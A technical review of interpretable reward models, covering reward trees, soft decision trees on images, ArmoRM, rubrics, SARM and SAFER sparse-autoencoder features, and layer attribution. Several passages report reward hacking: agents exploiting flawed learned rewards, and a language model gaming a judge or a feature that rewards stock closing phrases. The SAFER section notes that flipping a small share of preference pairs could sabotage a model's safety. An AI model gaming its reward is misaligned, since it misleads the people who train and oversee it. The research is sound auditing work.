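4. Remove tests one at a time, and keep the version with the lowest total of prediction errors plus a penalty for each leaf.

If trajectory $i$ has an estimated return $g_i$ and $T_i$ timesteps, of which $n_{i\ell}$ reach leaf $\ell$, the leaf's reward is

$$r_\ell = \frac{\sum_i n_{i\ell}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{i\ell}}.$$

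Suppose trajectories A and B have 20 timesteps each and estimated returns of −10 and −30. Each timestep of A then counts as −0.5 and each timestep of B as −1.5. A leaf with six timesteps from A and two from B has a reward of (−3 − 3)/8 = −0.75. A reader can trace this reward back to the eight timesteps, and then to the comparisons that involved A and B.

The equal division is crude, because a bad manoeuvre gets as much credit as a good one if the trajectory did well overall. Bewley and Lecue found it more robust than the more sophisticated schemes they tried, but it also caused several of the faults later found in the trees.

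### A 17-leaf tree for chasing an aircraft

Bewley and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a simulated jet has to fly in relation to a second aircraft. In the Chase task, the second aircraft turns at random, and the jet has to follow it without flying too low. An artificial labeller preferred whichever trajectory had the higher total of

$$-\big(\,|\text{distance}-20| + 10\times\text{line-of-sight error} + 5\times|\text{roll}| + 100\times[\text{altitude}<50]\,\big).$$

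The last bracket is 1 when the altitude is below 50 and 0 otherwise. For a distance of 25, a line-of-sight error of 0.1 and a roll of 0.2, the reward is −7 at an altitude of 60 and −107 at an altitude of 45.

The learning algorithm had access only to the labeller's choices, 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories. In their later paper on the same tasks, Bewley and colleagues explain that they chose the tree's 30 possible features after consulting engineers with experience in aerospace simulation. The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves, few enough to compare with the true formula by hand:

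| Part of the true reward | What the tree does |
|---|---|
| Large penalty below an altitude of 50 | gives low rewards below 50 |
| Best distance is 20 | never tests a distance below 43.3 |
| Penalty for line-of-sight error | gives higher rewards when the error is lower |
| No term for closing speed | gives lower rewards when the distance is growing |

With all other features equal, the tree gives the same reward at distances of 0, 20 and 43, so its distance tests do not discourage a collision. The distance term of the true reward is −20, 0 and −23 at these distances. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the comparisons contained too little information to locate the ideal distance.

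A summary statistic would have hidden this fault. Over all timesteps of the 200 trajectories the tree learned from, its rewards correlated highly with the true ones (0.903), even though the tree does not represent the ideal distance.

Inspecting the tree also revealed a leaf that contains only one timestep. The leaf received a high reward because that timestep came from the eighth-best of the 200 trajectories, even though the jet's distance from its target was more than 73 then. An agent that learned to reach this leaf would be rewarded for flying badly.

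The same tracing can support a reward as well as cast doubt on it. The low reward below the altitude limit came from 30 timesteps in four trajectories. Forty-nine comparisons paired one of these trajectories with one that visited the neighbouring leaf above the limit, and the labeller preferred the higher-flying trajectory every time.

To measure how much readability reduces performance, Bewley and colleagues trained agents on each learned reward and scored them with the true formula. The table gives the median loss over ten runs compared with training directly on the true formula, on a scale where random flying would lose 100%.

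| Task | Neural network (%) | Reward tree (%) | Reward tree, original splitting rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a straight path | 0.0 | 12.0 | 28.4 |
| Chase | −3.0 | 4.0 | 12.6 |
| Land | 1.4 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

A negative loss means the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true formula. Bewley and Lecue's original splitting rule minimised the spread of estimated returns within each leaf, while the newer rule directly minimises wrong predictions.

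The tree fell furthest behind the network on the path-following task, where the true reward is a weighted sum of three features. A tree gives every timestep in a leaf the same reward, so it can only approximate a linear reward in steps. A three-term sum would have been shorter than any tree and exactly right. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the gap between trees and networks shrinks as the true reward becomes less linear, but three tasks are too few to tell.

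### Faults in rewards learned from people

Bewley and Lecue also collected preferences from 62 people on four simpler tasks, using about 600 comparisons per task. The resulting agents landed a spacecraft and balanced a pendulum nearly as well as agents trained with an artificial labeller, but they failed to drive a car to a goal or cross a maze to reach food.

The car's tree gives the highest reward within 1.16 of the goal and a smaller one within 5.84, which is sensible. Further away, it penalises the car for leaving a corridor that extends about 1.6 on either side of the starting line, and inside the corridor it rewards facing away from the goal. The corridor comes from the recordings, in which the car always started facing right and most successful drives went straight ahead, so staying in the corridor was correlated with success. In one late episode, an agent drove straight ahead although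 the goal was behind it.

In the maze, the tree gave a large reward to the entire upper third instead of just the food. Most recorded trajectories that reached the upper third went on to the food, so dividing credit equally could not separate the value of reaching the upper third from the value of reaching the food.

Faults of this kind are easier to correct if people keep comparing trajectories while the agent learns. With one human labeller, Bewley and Lecue first stopped updating the lander's reward after 100 episodes. The tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the lander crashed. When they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the new tree penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the lander landed more softly.

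These trees are exact and short, and their terms have known meanings because engineers defined every feature before learning began. No comparable list of features exists for written answers or images.

### Trees that take images as input

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, avoid the need for hand-made features by using soft decision trees like those of Frosst and Hinton. They train the tree on the preference loss. If $P_\ell(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ reaches leaf $\ell$, the soft reward is

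$$r(x) = \sum_\ell P_\ell(x)\,r_\ell.$$

A trained tree can also give a hard reward, the reward of the most probable leaf. Suppose a tree has two leaves with rewards of 1 and 0. If the first leaf has a probability of 0.6, the soft reward is 0.6 and the hard reward is 1. If that probability drops to 0.49, the soft reward falls to 0.49 and the hard reward falls to 0. A single path through the tree explains the hard reward, but the hard reward gives the agent no sign of gradual improvement.

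The first experiment used CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole without running off its track. The true reward was 1 for every timestep with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. Kalra and Brown used recordings of random behaviour to train a tree with three tests and four leaves. The tree has only two inputs, so a heat map can show how each test responds to every combination of them.

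The heat maps show a clear boundary for the pole's angle but none for the cart's position. In the random recordings, the pole nearly always fell before the cart reached the edge, so the comparisons contained little evidence about position. The table gives the average true reward out of 200 for agents trained on each version.

| Reward used in training | Cart starts near the centre | Cart starts at the edge |
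|---|---|---|
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |
| Tree, hard reward | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, soft reward | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |

Under normal conditions, agents trained on the tree's reward balance the pole as well as agents trained on the true reward, so testing them would not reveal the missing boundary. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment. The network's reward also failed at the edge, but they had to train agents on it to find out, while the tree's heat maps showed the gap in advance. They already knew the recordings were biased in this way, so this wasn't a blind test. A better test would check whether readers find a fault that nobody has told them to look for.

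The next experiment replaced the two numbers with pictures. An agent moves around a grid where each square contains a handwritten digit that is also the square's reward. Three tests were enough to distinguish the digits 0 to 3. One separates 1 and 2 from 0 and 3, and the other two separate the digits within each pair. The heat maps show which strokes matter, such as the vertical line of the 1. Agents trained on the soft reward achieved 98.1% of the best possible return and those trained on the hard reward 95.3%, compared with 99.5% for a neural network.

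For the digits 0 to 9, Kalra and Brown used a tree four levels deep, with 15 tests. Performance barely dropped, at 97.3% for the soft reward and 92.9% for the hard one, but they found it hard to work out how the tree routes the digits.

The last experiment used two Atari video games, with four frames of 84 by 84 pixels as input. Heat maps of single pixels are not very informative for such images, so Kalra and Brown sorted the frames by their probability of going left at each test and looked at the two extremes. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the tree gives reward when bricks are already gone instead of at the moment when the ball hits one. The error does little harm in normal play because every hit removes a brick.

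The error was more serious in Beam Rider, a shooting game. The tree gives a high reward to frames in which the player is about to hit an enemy ship and none to frames in which the ship has just been hit. A yellow flash marks a destroyed ship, but the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently does not distinguish between them. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a neural network's reward did the same, so the error probably came from the recordings or the comparisons rather than the tree.

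The Atari trees were less useful as rewards. Averaged over the middle half of the results, the best trees scored 29.3 on Breakout and 94.9 on Beam Rider, compared with 48.9 and 254.9 for the network. Both trees used the soft reward, which combines all the leaves and so has no single path to read. Their tests also have no names, so a label like "missing bricks" is a person's description of a few extreme frames, and the test may respond to something else in the frames between them.

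### Scores built from rated attributes

For written answers, the most direct way to get named terms is to have people rate them. ArmoRM, a public reward model with about 8 billion parameters, predicts 19 such ratings. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes how a second component, the gate, sets the weight of each rating according to the prompt. The score is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,s_k(x,y),$$

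where $s_k$ is the predicted rating of answer $y$ on attribute $k$ and $g_k$ is that attribute's weight for prompt $x$.

Suppose an answer is rated 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. If the question is about medicines, and safety has a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, the answer scores 0.41. If the question is about cooking and the weights are reversed, the same ratings give a score of 0.69. Two answers to the same prompt get the same weights, so a reader can split the difference between their scores exactly into 19 parts, one for each rating.

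The list is short and uses ordinary words, but it doesn't explain why an answer got 0.2 for safety, because a network with billions of weights produces the ratings. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, and add that collecting ratings on many attributes is expensive and increases differences between labellers.

Min Li replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree. Li retrained only the last layer of a 27-billion-parameter reward model to predict people's 0-to-4 ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity in the HelpSteer2 dataset. Li then fitted a tree that uses the differences between two answers' predicted ratings to predict which answer people preferred. The tree has at most three levels of tests, so it has no more than seven tests and eight leaves. Each leaf contains the share of its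 training pairs in which people preferred the first answer.

On RewardBench, the tree scored 95.4%, compared with 94.3% for the original reward model. In a version with 8 billion parameters, the score rose from 93.1% to 94.5%. Both models with trees were also trained on HelpSteer2, which may account for some or all of the gain, so the comparison shows that the tree did no harm but doesn't show that it helped.

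The tree can compare two answers but cannot score a single answer, and it can output only eight levels of confidence, no matter how finely the ratings differ.

The tree's "helpfulness" is the output of a network trained to predict human ratings, and it may differ from what people mean by the word in ways the tree can't show. For example, the first test in the larger model's tree separates helpfulness differences at about 0.03, but human raters can only choose whole numbers, so nobody could check such a difference by rating the answers again.

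Even an accurate helpfulness rating explains little, because "people prefer the more helpful answer" nearly restates the preference it is meant to explain. The same trees were more informative when Li used them to compare judges. Li asked 34 language models to choose between answers, showing each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent choices. The trees fitted to people's choices and to GPT-4o's both test helpfulness first and then correctness. The tree for Llama 3.1 8B tests verbosity first, which suggests that this model tends to choose long answers. All these trees used the human ratings, so the differences between them come from the judges' choices.

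### Rubrics

Rubric-based rewards, a more recent approach, replace general attributes with criteria specific to each prompt. A developer, or a language model following the developer's instructions, writes the criteria for a good answer. Another language model judges whether an answer meets each one, and the score is a weighted sum of the verdicts. For a question about a painkiller, the rubric might give five points for the correct maximum dose, three for a warning about alcohol and two for citing no invented sources. An answer that lacked only the warning would get seven out of ten.

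The sum is exact and short, as in ArmoRM, and a large network still supplies every term, but a person can check the terms. Anyone with a reference book can look up whether an answer gives the right dose, whereas there is no such way to check a helpfulness rating of 3.2. The score can still be wrong, despite its clear explanation, if the language model in training finds wording that satisfies the judge without meeting the criterion, or if the rubric omits something important.

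### SARM and its sparse features

A sparse autoencoder supplies terms without any ratings. Zhang and colleagues use one in SARM, a reward model whose last step is a weighted sum of dictionary features. They first train the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using the activations at the last token of each sentence, because these tend to reflect the sentence as a whole. They then discard all later layers and compute the score as

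$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Finally, they train the weights and the language model's remaining layers on ordinary preferences, while the part of the autoencoder that computes the features stays fixed.

SARM's dictionary has 16 times as many features as the layer has activations, so a layer with 4,096 activations gets 65,536 features. Only the strongest of these, at most 192, count toward the score for any one answer. The score is computed from the features alone, so the list of their contributions is complete, whereas rewriting an existing probe in terms of features is only approximate.

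GPT-4o named the features based on passages that activate them. The weights in the paper's examples have sensible signs, with −0.00088 for "harmful actions and advice" and +0.00080 for "calculations and programming".

The example passages don't always fit the feature names neatly. A feature named "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, but one of its three example passages is a stock invitation to ask further questions. If the feature responds to such phrases, SARM raises the score of any answer that ends with one, and a language model could easily learn to exploit this. Another feature, "derogatory and offensive", has a negative weight and responds to a mild joke about people of several nationalities in a bar.

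Retraining the lower layers can also change what the features mean, because the autoencoder learned its dictionary from the original language model and preference training changes the activations it receives. For example, if a programming feature has a positive weight, training could lead the layers below to activate it for any well-structured answer. GPT-4o named the features once this training was complete, so the names can reflect such a change, but nothing in the training encourages each feature to keep a single meaning.

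Accuracy did not suffer, as results on RewardBench 2 show:

| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 7.5 | 66.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 7.5 | 71.8 |
| SARM, random weights instead of the trained autoencoder | 4.3 | 68.4 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on every token | 4.3 | 71.5 |
| SARM | 4.3 | 73.6 |

The drop to 68.4 with random weights suggests that the dictionary itself helps, beyond adding parameters. Kantamneni and colleagues found no such benefit from dictionary features in probes, but SARM also retrains the layers that feed the dictionary.

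Zhang and colleagues then changed the weight of one feature that was more active in safe answers than in unsafe ones. The scores of preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while the scores of other answers hardly changed. The formula guarantees that changing $w_i$ can't affect an answer in which feature $i$ is inactive, so the experiment's informative finding is that the feature was active mainly in the intended answers. Adjusting the weight lets an operator modify a reward model without retraining it, though the paper doesn't report how many choices between answers changed.

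### Finding safety features in preference data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, leave the reward model as it is and use an autoencoder to examine the data that trained it. They built reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters from about 102,000 pairs of answers, mostly about safety, and trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on the activations. For each feature, they added up its strength over all preferred answers, $h^+$, and over all rejected ones, $h^-$, and computed

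$$s = \frac{h^+-h^-}{h^++h^-+C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^++h^-$ over all features. The constant stops rare features from dominating. If $C$ is 30, a feature with totals of 90 and 30 gets a value of 0.4, while one with totals of 2 and 0 gets only 0.06.

GPT-4o rated the highest-ranked features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the top rating. Its ratings matched those of human annotators for more than 80% of a random sample of 500 features. This shows that people and GPT-4o interpret the passages similarly, though both could be wrong about what a feature does in the reward model.

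GPT-4o describes the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but the feature's value of $s$ is +0.59, so it is more active in the preferred answers. This may be because safe answers often name the harm they refuse to assist with. "Discusses harm, often to reject it" may therefore be a better description. An auditor who relied on GPT-4o's description would get the direction of the feature's effect wrong.

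To test the 32 features together, Shi and colleagues used them to find the pairs that most strongly favour safe answers. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in these pairs, 5% of the total, and trained new reward models. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, alongside results for two other ways of choosing the pairs.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | Safety, 1B (%) | Chat, 1B (%) | Safety, 3B (%) | Chat, 3B (%) |
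|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the reward model's score difference | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The features picked out pairs that matter for safety but hardly matter for chat. Swapping 0.5% of pairs, or roughly 500, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1%. This is good evidence that the set of features tracks a real property of the data. The researchers acknowledge that the same method could be used to sabotage a model. They didn't try an ordinary text classifier for safety, which might have found much the same pairs without an autoencoder.

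The benefit of using the features to clean the data was less clear. Removing the 4% of pairs that least favoured safety raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. But the paper reports the larger model's accuracy with 8% removed as 95.95% in one place and 94.83% in another. The second figure is no better than the accuracy with nothing removed, so gains of one or two points may be within the variation between training runs.

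### Attributing a score to the network's layers

Most existing reward models have neither a tree nor a dictionary. Nadaf's library, reward-lens, splits their scores among the network's own components. In the language models behind these reward models, each layer adds the output of an attention step and of a feed-forward step to a running total of activations. The score head then multiplies the final total by a weight vector $w$. Multiplying each addition by $w$ separately gives

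$$r = w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell}\big(w\cdot \mathrm{attn}_\ell + w\cdot \mathrm{ff}_\ell\big) + b,$$

where $h_0$ is the activation at the input and $b$ is a constant. A network with 32 layers has 65 contributions besides the constant. They add up to the score exactly, once the rescaling that the network applies before the head has been absorbed into $w$.

A component's contribution in this list can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. Suppose one component contributes +3, and a later component takes its output as input and contributes −2 as a result. Removing the first component would also eliminate the second's contribution, so the score would fall by 1, not 3. If the later contribution were −4, removing the first component would raise the score by 1.

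Nadaf measured how often such differences matter by comparing each component's contribution with the change in the score when he swapped that component's activations between two answers. He used about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench and tested Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model and ArmoRM. The rank correlation between contributions and effects was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. It would be close to 1 if the contributions were a good guide to the effects.

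ArmoRM's figure needs some caution because the model has no single weight vector. By default, the library averages the model's 19 vectors, which ignores the gate. Swapping activations is also an imperfect standard because it can put the network in a state that no real answer would produce, though the library includes a check for this. Skywork has an ordinary score head, so the weight-vector problem doesn't apply to it. Its negative correlation means that the components with the largest contributions tended to have somewhat smaller effects.

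Nadaf suggests that other parts of the network compensate when one component changes. The depth at which the score difference forms may also contribute. In Skywork, the score difference between two answers reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. Early layers may do work that everything later depends on while adding almost nothing along $w$ themselves.

SARM and ArmoRM avoid this problem in their last step. Their features and ratings enter the final sum directly, and no later component can compensate for a missing term. Removing one term therefore changes the score by exactly that term's contribution, provided the other terms and the weights stay the same. This lets an auditor establish that the "ethical considerations" feature raised a score. To find out why the feature was active, the auditor has to examine the earlier layers, where a component's contribution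 is again an unreliable guide to its effect.
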